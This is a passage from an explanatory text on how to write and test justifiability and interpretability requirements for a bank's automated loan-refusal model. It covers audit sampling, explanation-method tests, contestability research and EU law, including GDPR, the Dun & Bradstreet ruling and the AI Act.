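| Qualifier | The strength and limits of the claim | The risk is an estimate, and the refusal covers only this application |
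| Rebuttal | The conditions that would defeat the claim | One of the missed payments belongs to someone else |

Written out like this, the argument clearly fails, because the data give a risk of 21% and the warrant doesn't support a refusal at that level. The letter that mentioned only her two missed payments contained the claim and some of the data. Readers had to supply the warrant themselves, and many would have assumed one that made the refusal sound reasonable.

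### Ten questions about a decision

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, turns similar parts into ten questions that a reader should be able to answer from the record of a decision:

1. What did someone assert, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision-maker use?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Under which rule, and how did they apply it?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
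7. What does that status not establish?
8. What must stay true for it to hold?
9. Can someone else repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. On what grounds can someone challenge it, and where?

Claim, data and warrant correspond to questions 1, 3 and 5. Brandes matches the decision-maker's authority with Toulmin's backing, the limits in question 7 with the qualifier, and the conditions in question 8 with the rebuttals. The other questions mostly concern features of institutional decisions that arguments lack, such as a period of validity and a route of appeal.

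To defend the list, Brandes removes one answer at a time and asks whether a reader could still explain the decision, judge how much to rely on it, repeat it and challenge it. Without an answer to question 7, for example, another lender might treat the refusal as a finding that the applicant doesn't pay her debts.

Brandes also tried the questions on a public EU database in which online platforms give their reasons for restricting content. In 18 of 25 statements, each from a different platform, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The sample is small and nearly all from a single day, but it suggests that an organisation can fill in every field of a form without giving a reason.

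A program can check that a record's fields are filled in and consistent, but a person has to judge whether the entries are specific enough to use. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether they are true. To demonstrate this, Brandes took an invented record of a decision on which the annotators had disagreed and rewrote it to report unanimity. The false record passed all four of his automatic checks. An auditor could expose it only by comparing it with a log that the decision-maker didn't write.

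In another invented record, every entry was true but the software had misapplied its own rule. Brandes counts this record as sufficient because a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule to the listed evidence. A justifiability requirement has to be stricter, because a bank could keep a complete and accurate record of a refusal that was unjustified.

### A requirement for loan refusals

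The bank's requirement could read as follows.

> When the software refuses an applicant, it records reasons that are true of her, are grounds that the lending policy permits, and are sufficient for refusal without any factor that the policy forbids. Reasons are sufficient if the risk formula, with the postcode term deleted, gives a risk above 25%. The bank sends the applicant the reasons, the data behind them, the risk calculated without the postcode, and the 25% limit. Auditors who did not help to build the software check the refusals. The bank withdraws any refusal that fails the check and decides the application again. It stops automatic refusals unless the auditors can show that fewer than about 1% fail.

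The refusal of the applicant with two missed payments meets the first two conditions but fails the third, since her risk without the postcode term is 21%. The refusal of the applicant with three missed payments meets all three, since her risk without the term is 38%. The requirement allows the bank to keep the postcode term as long as no refusal depends on it. A bank that wanted to ban postcodes altogether would need a further requirement about the model's inputs.

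The software has to record the reasons at the time of the refusal because, as Brandes notes, a reader can't tell an accurate record written later from a rationalisation. One of his automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

The requirement must also specify how to exclude postcode from the calculation. Deleting the postcode term treats every applicant as if she lived in group 0. The bank could instead give everyone the average postcode value, which was 0.2 in the earlier example. For an applicant who earns 25,000 euros and has missed two payments, the first method gives a risk of 24% and the second gives 26%. Both methods ignore where she lives, but only the second would justify refusing her. If the contract didn't specify the method, the supplier could use whichever one made more refusals pass.

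If nobody can read the model, the bank has no postcode term to delete. It could train a second, simpler model on the permitted inputs alone and use it to test whether those inputs support each refusal. This wouldn't show why the first model produced the refusal.

### How many refusals to check

A program can check the second and third conditions for every refusal. The first takes more work, because someone has to compare the bank's data with payslips and payment records. The auditors will probably have to check it on a random sample of refusals.

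If a share *p* of all refusals fail, the chance that *n* random refusals include no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if the auditors find no failures in 300 refusals, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after a sample with no failures is about 3/*n*.

If the bank refuses 20,000 applicants a year, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 200 unjustified refusals. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditors would need to check about 3,000 refusals and find no failures. The limit also applies only to refusals as a whole. If the sample includes 15 refusals of self-employed applicants and all 15 pass, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 18%.

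Requiring a sample with no failures can reject good systems. Even if only one refusal in 1,000 fails, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one failure. The bank could instead check 473 refusals and allow one failure. This gives the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but lowers the good system's chance of failing the test to about 8%.

The auditors should draw the sample themselves, from a copy of the records that the lending staff can't edit. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

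### When reviewers disagree

The calculation assumes that the auditors classify every refusal correctly. If they miss half of the unjustified ones, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 2%. The bank can estimate how many they miss by secretly adding refusals it knows to be unjustified.

A harder problem is that reviewers may disagree about what counts as a reason. In Brandes' study, a language model graded the 25 platform statements and Brandes checked its grades. Under the original grading standard, a statement got full marks for explaining how a rule applied if it named the relevant feature of the item, even in general terms. One platform, for instance, had restricted an item "because it contains pre-owned products". A stricter reading accepted only a factual finding about the particular item. Seven statements got full marks under the original standard,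 but only one did under the stricter reading. It explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use.

The texts were identical, but the pass rate fell from 28% to 4%. The same could happen with the bank's letters if one auditor accepts "poor payment history" and another insists on the number and dates of the missed payments. The bank should therefore add examples of passing and failing reasons to the requirement, including some borderline ones, before grading starts.

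Two reviewers should then grade the same refusals independently. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when nearly everything passes. Two reviewers who each pass 95% of refusals at random would agree on 90.5% of them, so 92% agreement would be barely better than chance. A more informative measure is how many of the refusals that at least one reviewer failed were failed by both.

If the reviewers still disagree after training, the norm is probably too vague. If a policy tells staff to "weigh" income against payment record, reviewers will disagree about some cases however large the sample is. The bank can add a limit to the policy, or acknowledge that it is testing whether reviewers find a refusal acceptable. It should not claim a failure rate below 1% if honest reviewers disagree about 5% of the cases.

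### How an applicant can challenge a refusal

A random audit will miss most individual mistakes, so the bank also needs to let applicants challenge refusals. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation that proposed a right to challenge algorithms. The submitters did not agree on what such a right involves, but called on decision-makers to settle what people can challenge. The bank, for example, has to say whether an applicant can dispute the 25% limit itself or only how the bank applied it.

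Henin and Le Métayer, who tie justification to norms outside the system, developed Algocate, an interactive tool for challenging decisions. It produces evidence for and against a decision based on those norms. For the loan, the evidence against refusal would include the policy's rule on permitted grounds and the applicant's 21% risk. The evidence for refusal would include her missed payments, and the tool would need a rule that the limit outweighs them.

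Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider this idea sound but hard to put into practice. It requires a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. The bank's policy is simple enough for that, but the principles for allocating kidneys are not.

Freiesleben and colleagues instead ask what evidence should make a decision-maker, by its own standards, reverse a decision. They argue that the usual explanations are too weak to require this. Suppose LIME suggests that the applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That would be a sign that the model is wrong about some similar applicants, but the model could still be right about her. They propose three stronger kinds of evidence.

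The simplest is a wrong input. If one of the applicant's two missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name, her risk under the bank's own formula is 17%, and the bank should accept her.

Another is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and perform equally well. If 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would accept her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision her true risk warrants. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model drawn at random from this process has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

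The disagreement among the models shows that the data don't settle her case. It doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing her is correct, the 30 models that accept her are mistaken, and the bank's model isn't among them. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review her case, but a weak reason to reverse the refusal without further evidence.

The remaining kind, overruling evidence, concerns facts the model never considered. The applicant might show that she missed both payments because her previous bank's computers failed. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a theorem that it never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker has the best possible estimates both with and without it.

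If this is a claim about the number of mistakes, it can be false under the bank's 25% limit. If 100 applicants each have a 24% risk of default, the bank accepts them all, and about 24 default. If new evidence then divides them into 50 with a 22% risk and 50 with a 26% risk, the bank refuses the second 50, of whom about 37 would have repaid, and about 11 of the first 50 default. The bank has now made about 48 mistakes instead of 24. The extra evidence still helps if one default is as bad as three wrong refusals, which is the trade-off that a 25% limit implies. When each default counts as three mistakes, the total falls from 72 to 70.

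The bank will rarely have a model that includes the new fact, so the applicant will usually have to argue that the fact lowers her risk, and someone at the bank will have to judge her argument.

### Errors that the model can't reveal

The postcode refusal fits none of these three kinds well, because the applicant objects that the bank used a forbidden ground, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote (2026) include them in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They argue that a person can contest a decision if changing a forbidden factor alone would have reversed it, even if that factor wasn't the main reason, and the postcode refusal meets this test.

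Testing for forbidden factors becomes laborious when there are several. A model might still reject a candidate if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were, so a tester would have to try every combination. Five factors have 31 combinations. The bank's requirement avoids this work by removing all the forbidden factors at once.

Huang and Grote also describe errors that lie outside the model's logic. Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's system refuses her because her ratio of debt to income is too high. The ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error, a faulty formula or old data. Even a perfect account of how the model used the ratio wouldn't reveal the error. She could work it out if the bank told her the ratio at which it would have accepted her, but it might tell her something else. Huang and Grote propose having applicants confirm the data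 that the bank holds about them. The loan requirement therefore obliges the bank to send each applicant her data.

They distinguish the evidence that should trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision. The bank could review a refusal whenever an applicant produces a payslip that conflicts with its records, and reverse it if the corrected risk is 25% or lower. If the bank required the stronger evidence for both steps, it would turn away applicants who had found a real problem but couldn't yet prove that it changed the result.

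Both papers propose letting people test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. Huang and Grote favour a limit because someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or infer private information. They also suggest giving people a case worker, since applicants may not know which questions to ask. A case worker would help applicants who can't judge their own case, but would also make each challenge more expensive.

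Kolarova and Schmude propose four principles for the justification a person receives. It should be normative, describing the values and aims behind the system, and argumentative, including more than one point of view. It should also be challengeable, inviting the reader to object, and relational, suiting the relationship between the institution and the reader.

Kolarova and Schmude illustrate the principles with a system for rating jobseekers, which Austria's employment agency planned to use until the authorities stopped it in 2020. One sheet lists points on both sides of whether misclassification could harm jobseekers. Another lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided development. They suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets those principles in use.

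The added sheet is the most useful for a requirement because an auditor could check whether it is true. A balanced list of arguments may help a jobseeker decide what to object to, but it doesn't commit the agency to anything. The bank could enclose such a sheet with its letter, but the letter would still need to state the applicant's risk and the limit.

### Making the case for the whole system

The bank also has to justify using the software at all. Engineers often make this kind of argument in an assurance case, a structured document that starts with the main claim that a system has some property, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The structure resembles Toulmin's, but Brandes points out that a developer writes an assurance case about a system, while a decision record concerns one decision.

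The bank's main claim might be that fewer than 1% of its refusals are unjustified under its policy. It would have to support at least the following:

- The reference calculation correctly implements the policy, as shown by test cases with known answers.
- The risk estimates match what happened to past borrowers.
- The data about applicants are accurate, as shown by the auditors' sample.
- Applicants can challenge refusals, and reviewers correct the mistakes they find.

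Huang and Grote use "justification" only for this level, where the question is whether an organisation should use a model for everyone it affects. They place the burden of proof here on developers and decision-makers, whereas someone who contests a decision usually has to find the error herself. They also point out that a model can reliably predict the wrong thing. In one well-known case, a model used health costs as a proxy for health needs, although costs may not capture needs adequately. An assurance case should therefore defend the choice of what to predict, which the auditors wouldn't question if they only checked refusals against the policy.

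The auditors could also look for contradictions between the reasons in different letters, which might expose a pretext. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, found that the justifications for a system's decisions often contradict one another. They found no intuitive threshold for telling whether the contradictions came from bad faith or from the need to keep justifications simple. A contradiction is therefore a reason to investigate, and a low number of contradictions shouldn't count as proof of honesty in an assurance case.

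The author of an assurance case usually wants the system approved. A reviewer should therefore require the bank to also list what would defeat each claim, like the rebuttals in Toulmin's scheme. For example, if the bank retrains the formula, the old sample no longer supports the 1% claim, and the auditors have to draw a new sample.

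## Writing and testing an interpretability requirement

Engineers who ask for an interpretable model often have no way to tell whether they have received one. *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (Habibullah, 2025) reports a lack of standardized metrics for machine-learning requirements in general. *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) advises developers to keep a catalogue of measurements. Its sample entries include formulas for accuracy and reliability but none for interpretability.

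People define interpretability differently, which makes it hard to agree on a measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if someone can explain it to people in terms they understand. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, also count transparent models as interpretable, and suggest asking whether a person could work out the same outputs from the inputs in reasonable time. A bank clerk with a calculator could do that for every loan applicant without noticing that the formula treats people from some districts as worse risks. A bank that wants its staff to learn what the model picked up from past loans needs a different test.

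### Rebuilding a model from its records

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* proposes to replace interpretability, which it calls "an immeasurable requirement", with a list of things developers must save. Vonderhaar and colleagues first reduce interpretability to provenance, the recorded origin of a model's behaviour. They then reduce provenance to individual records. For a linear regression with one input, they write seven requirements. Three are general, and demand interpretations for the user, traceability, and records to support it. The other four name the records:

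- the training data
- the test data
- the preprocessing steps
- the fitted function

To check whether these records were enough, they rebuilt a public example in Microsoft Excel. They removed the empty entries, standardised the input and fitted a line. The line matched the function from the original code.

They also tried the approach on a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. They could not simulate this model directly, so they required developers to save the selected inputs and a set of counterfactual explanations, which are changes to a person's details that would reverse the prediction. They drew a diagram with predictions of high income inside a sphere and the rest outside it. The diagram shows how someone might use the counterfactuals, but it doesn't test whether anyone understands the model.

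The records are still worth demanding. Caruana and colleagues, for example, had to go back to the data to make sense of their strange heart-rate graph. But someone could use the saved data, code and weights of a huge neural network to reproduce it exactly without learning anything about how it works. The spreadsheet exercise produced an interpretation because a straight line is easy to read. And a supplier who is required to save explanations can meet that requirement even if the explanations are wrong.

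### High fidelity, no explanation

People often interpret an unreadable model through a surrogate, which they usually test by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it agrees with the model. Suppose the bank switches to an unreadable model that refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that accepts everyone agrees with the model on the other 900, so its fidelity is 90%, yet it explains none of the refusals. The bank can avoid this problem by requiring separate fidelity figures for refusals and acceptances, because this surrogate would score 0% on refusals.

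Separate figures can still be high when the surrogate is wrong about the most important cases. Suppose 15 of the 100 refusals depend on the applicant's postcode, which is a forbidden ground, and a surrogate copies the model perfectly except that it leaves postcodes out. It agrees with the model on 985 of the 1,000 applicants and on 85 of the 100 refusals, but the 15 it gets wrong are the people whose refusals depend on their postcode. To catch this, a tester could compare the surrogate with the model on pairs of applicants who differ only in their postcode.

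Ward and Habli cite research on three other ways an explanation with high fidelity can still mislead. It may not capture causes, it may be one of several quite different explanations that fit the model equally well, or it may change a great deal when the input changes slightly.

That last problem is a lack of stability, which a tester can measure by making small changes to an applicant's details and comparing the explanations. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) cites studies which found that some methods are too unstable and others too stable to be accurate about individual cases. A program that attributes every refusal to the applicant's payment record is perfectly stable, but it is wrong whenever the refusal had another cause. If a model treats applicants very differently just above and just below a certain income, a faithful explanation has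 to change there too. So instability is a warning sign mainly when the explanation changes and the model's behaviour doesn't.

### Can people predict the model?

A computer can measure fidelity and stability, but neither shows whether anyone understands the interpretation. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tasks that come closer to testing understanding. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would change it. For the applicant with two missed payments, a correct answer would be to raise her income to about 40,000 euros.

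Forward-simulation scores, like fidelity scores, can be misleadingly high when one outcome is much more common than the other. If the model accepts 90% of applicants, a participant who always answers "accept" will be right 90% of the time, so about half the test cases should be refusals. The experiment also needs a control group that doesn't see the explanation, because most people would guess that missed payments count against an applicant.

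Good predictions are evidence that people know what the model does, but as the house-price experiments showed, such people can still miss its mistakes.

### Explanations that ignore the model

An explanation can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests for this.

1. In the model test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroyed what it had learned. They then compared the saliency maps from before and after.
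2. In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

A map that depends on what the network learned should change substantially in both tests. This happened with the plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and with GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. But maps from a third method, guided backpropagation, stayed almost the same when the researchers randomised the weights. Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model.

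People can't reliably spot the problem by eye. In a map made with a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. By then, the ranking of the map's positive and negative values had almost no correlation with the ranking in the original map.

These tests are better for rejecting explanations than for approving them. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass the model test, because new weights would produce different noise. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the model test's results depend on the images. Each image in the study combined several objects, and the researchers knew which one determined the label. They trained one network to predict a shape, for example, and another to predict a digit. Guided backpropagation passed this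 modified test.

The bank could check an interpretation more directly by building a task with a known answer. For example, it could generate artificial loan records in which missed payments matter only for borrowers with low incomes, train a model on them, and see whether the explanations reveal this. It would have to confirm that the model had learned the planted relationship, since otherwise a faithful explanation would fail the test. Even if the method finds a simple planted relationship, it may miss a complicated one in real data.

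### When methods disagree

Another common check is to run several explanation methods on the same prediction and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The researchers developed six measures of agreement from these interviews. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the most important inputs that two explanations have in common. Sign agreement counts a shared input only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both explanations, and rank agreement counts it only if it has the same rank in both.

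Disagreement between explanations doesn't always mean that one is wrong. The table shows three explanations of why the bank refused the applicant with two missed payments, all calculated exactly from the loan formula.

| Input | Gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Missed payments | +0.8 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Postcode group | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The gradient and SHAP give income opposite signs, so their sign agreement is only two thirds, but both are correct. The gradient shows that a higher income would reduce her risk, while SHAP shows that her income makes her riskier than the average applicant because she earns less. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the amount each term adds to her score and moves income from third place to second. Rank agreement with the plain gradient is therefore one third, even though anyone can verify both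 columns.

Krishna and colleagues found a similar split on a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients. But the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. One likely reason is that they measure different things, as the columns in the loan table do.

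Other disagreements come from errors. The researchers suggest that approximations get worse as models become more complex, and they often found more disagreement on neural networks than on logistic regression. Practitioners had no good way to decide which explanation to trust. In 86% of responses to an online study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that they didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

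Making agreement the fit criterion would be a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. A supplier could therefore train a model to meet an agreement target, and the bank would still have to check whether the explanations were correct.

### Counterfactuals far from any real case

Counterfactual explanations are attractive for loans because they show applicants what to change. But an uninterpretable model may behave strangely in regions where it had no training data, and a counterfactual may depend on that behavior. Laugel and colleagues therefore test whether each counterfactual is "justified", meaning that a continuous path connects it to a real example that the model classified correctly, and the model's prediction stays the same along the whole path. Their use of the word is technical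 and doesn't refer to any norm.

To estimate how common unsupported counterfactuals are, the study generated many artificial cases around each real one, grouped those that the model assigned to the opposite class, and looked for groups with no such path to a real example. Across four datasets, between 29% and 81% of the real cases had at least one unsupported counterfactual nearby.

The risk to a typical applicant is lower than those percentages suggest. In the criminal reoffending dataset, which had the 81% figure, an average of 27% of nearby counterfactuals were unsupported. The researchers also tested three methods for generating counterfactuals on cases where this share was at least 25%. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the results were supported, but on a small dataset about iris flowers, as few as 63% were.

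Logistic regression has no unsupported counterfactuals, so the bank's formula passes this test automatically. The formula would still produce the advice to move to another district, which would get the applicant accepted but probably wouldn't make her more likely to repay. The test shows that the model's answer has some support in the data, but not that the advice is good.

### Matching the test to the claim

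Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels:

- An application-grounded evaluation tests people on the real task. The bank's own analysts would look for faults in the model that the bank plans to use.
- A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, often with people who aren't experts. Members of the public might predict the decisions of a small loan model.
- A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program might count the terms in the formula or calculate a surrogate's fidelity.

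Functionally grounded tests, which don't involve people, are the cheapest, but they measure only proxies for human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. They also want the test to match the claim. For example, a fidelity score isn't enough evidence for a supplier's claim that an interpretation helps analysts find discrimination.

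Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, provide a useful form for such requirements, in which the quality of an explanation must reach a threshold set by the people who will use it. In their example, a nurse and a hospital robot compete for the same medical kit, and the nurse rates, from 1 to 5, the explanations of who gets it. The system passes if the average rating is above 4. Ratings are a poor measure of quality, however. Kim and colleagues' participants rated a language model's explanations almost equally well whether its answers were right or wrong. The bank could use the same form but measure quality by the share of decisions that analysts predict correctly.

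Some research on language models uses a stricter functional test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accepted a description of a weight only if most of the weight's effect occurred where the description applied. Even in the model that did best on this test, most weights did not pass reliably, so a contract that required such a description of every weight would be impossible to fulfil at present.

An interpretation that scores well is still of little use if it reaches the wrong people. Ward and Habli provide a reusable argument for the interpretability part of an assurance case. Its main claim is that the system is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. To support this claim, developers must argue that they chose the right method, that the interpretation reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting, and that the audience can understand its format.

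Ward and Habli apply this to a system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral. They argue that clinicians can follow the system because clinicians work in the same two stages. They call this explanation faithful by definition because it is the system's own logic.

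That is true of the order of the stages, but it does not show what either network has learned. A clinician could find a mistake in the map by checking it against the scan. But if the diagnostic network had learned a relationship like the asthma rule, she could look at a perfect map and still not notice it. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient on their own.

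### A requirement for the loan model

The bank has to decide who needs the interpretation and when. Ward suggests in *Interpretability requirements* that developers generally need to understand a model's overall logic, while end users need explanations of individual decisions. The bank's justifiability requirement already gives applicants the reasons for their refusals, so its interpretability requirement can focus on the analysts who inspect the whole model before the bank uses it.

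> Before the bank uses a new or retrained risk model, credit analysts who did not build it must be able to learn which inputs raise or lower the estimated risk, by how much, and for which applicants. They report every relationship that looks false or that the lending policy forbids. The head of lending resolves each report in writing before the model goes into use.

The model meets the requirement if it passes four tests:

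1. **Rebuilding.** Using only the saved data and preprocessing steps, an analyst refits the model and gets the same weights to two decimal places.
2. **Stability.** The bank refits the model 200 times on random resamples of its past loans. Every weight keeps its sign in at least 190 of them.
3. **Prediction.** Ten analysts study the model, and each predicts its decisions on 20 new applicants, half of whom it refuses. At least nine analysts get 18 or more right.
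4. **Planted faults.** The bank alters copies of its loan records to train 14 models that have each learned one false relationship. It mixes them with 14 models trained on unaltered records. A panel of analysts identifies all 14 faults and wrongly reports a planted fault in no more than two of the other models.

The thresholds are a matter of choice, but the bank can calculate how likely a guessing analyst or an unreliable panel would be to meet them. An analyst who guessed would have about a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 decisions right. A panel that missed one fault in five on average would have a 4.4% chance of finding all 14, if its chance of finding each fault were independent of the others. The unaltered models are necessary because without them a panel could pass by reporting a fault in every model.

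The bank's formula would probably pass the first and third tests easily, and a large file of past loans might be enough for the second. Finding the planted faults could be much harder. Suppose the bank once gave intensive help to borrowers with four or more missed payments, and most of them repaid. As with the asthma rule, a model trained on those records might underestimate the risk of similar applicants who won't get the help. In a generalized additive model, analysts could see the risk fall on the graph after the fourth missed payment. The loan formula is easier to read, but it has only one weight for missed payments, so the same fault might only lower that weight from 0.8 to 0.6, which an analyst would have little reason to suspect.

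If the bank used an unreadable model with a surrogate, it would need further tests. It could require the surrogate to match the model on at least 95% of refusals and 95% of acceptances, and to give the right answer for pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. The analysts would then take the prediction and planted-fault tests using the surrogate, but the testers would mark their answers against the original model.

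Passing all four tests wouldn't make the postcode term acceptable. The analysts would see its weight of 0.5 and report it, because the policy doesn't permit postcodes as a ground for refusal. The head of lending would then have to remove the term, or make sure no refusal depended on it, before the bank scored its first applicant.

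## What the law demands of each

Few laws use the words "justifiable" or "interpretable". Legislators instead refer to "meaningful information", "principal reasons" or a duty to give reasons. Most of the duties below require an organisation to disclose what produced a decision, but few require it to show that the decision was right.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person consents to. In those two cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to their own data and, for such automated decisions,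 to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The leading ruling on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

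The Court held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used. It can't satisfy this duty by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the agency from this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

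This duty requires a faithful account of how the agency reached its decision. Even a sound argument that a second program wrote afterwards would not satisfy it unless the argument also described what the agency had done. The Court writes that people must be able to understand the "reasons" for a decision before they contest it. By "reasons" it means those that led to the decision, which may be bad.

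The duty doesn't require a readable model. A bank can rerun its model with a different income to see how the result would have changed, even if nobody can read the model's weights. It would be harder for the bank to describe the principles that an unreadable model actually applied, and the ruling doesn't settle how detailed that description must be.

CK may also be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving her the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year. She could have used the list to check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt these recommendations. It pointed out that she can check her own data under a different part of Article 15, but correct data don't prove that the agency has described its method honestly.

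### The loan letter under European rules

Suppose the bank's software refuses the applicant with two missed payments and no employee is involved. The bank could comply by writing:

> We used your income of 30,000 euros, your two missed payments and your postcode. Our software put your risk of default at 31%, and we refuse anyone above 25%. With one missed payment, your risk would have been 17%. With an income of 40,000 euros, it would have been just under 25%. With a postcode in the other group, it would have been 21%.

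The bank might try to send a shorter letter. The bank has to disclose that it used her postcode, but the ruling doesn't specify how many variations she should see, so it might include only the one about missed payments. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), isn't binding, but it adds that she must be able to understand how the data "have been used", which would make the shorter letter harder to defend.

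In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects to relying on such variations because whoever selects them gains power over the person who receives them. Her example is an algorithm that advises parents on what to change to keep their child. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. The bank has a milder form of this power over the loan applicant if it mentions only what she should change about herself and leaves out the postcode.

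Even the full letter doesn't include the bank's policy against using postcodes, because the bank has to tell her only the principles its software applied, and the software never applied that one. If she learns of the policy some other way, she can use the 21% figure to make her argument.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it didn't have to tell CK anything more because its method was a trade secret. Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

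The trade-secret objection is partly valid for simple models. A competitor who obtained the loan letter could estimate the model's weights by converting the letter's four risks to log-odds and subtracting. This gives 0.79 for a missed payment, 0.52 for the postcode and 0.30 for 10,000 euros of income, very close to the true weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The competitor could then calculate the constant of −2.0. The bank could reveal much less by leaving the percentages out of the variations and writing only that it would have accepted the applicant with one missed payment, which would still tell her what tipped the decision.

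The Court's solution protects secrets without letting companies make the final decision on what stays secret, but it can be too slow for most people to pursue a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025, partly because it had suspended the case to wait for another ruling, and the Vienna court then still had to apply its decision.

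### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR right doesn't cover every decision that involves a model. In 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. But if a bank clerk seriously weighs the bank's own score against other evidence before refusing credit, the refusal probably falls outside Article 22.

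Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many decisions in which a system assists a human decision-maker. The person affected can demand an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". The first explanation describes the system and the second comes closer to giving reasons, but neither has to show that the decision was justified.

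Article 13 instead addresses deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, and requires those systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring interpretability, although a deployer might be able to interpret a score without knowing what relationships the model learned from its data. The provider, which develops the system and puts it into service under its own name, is responsible for meeting the requirement. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, so it has this duty towards itself.

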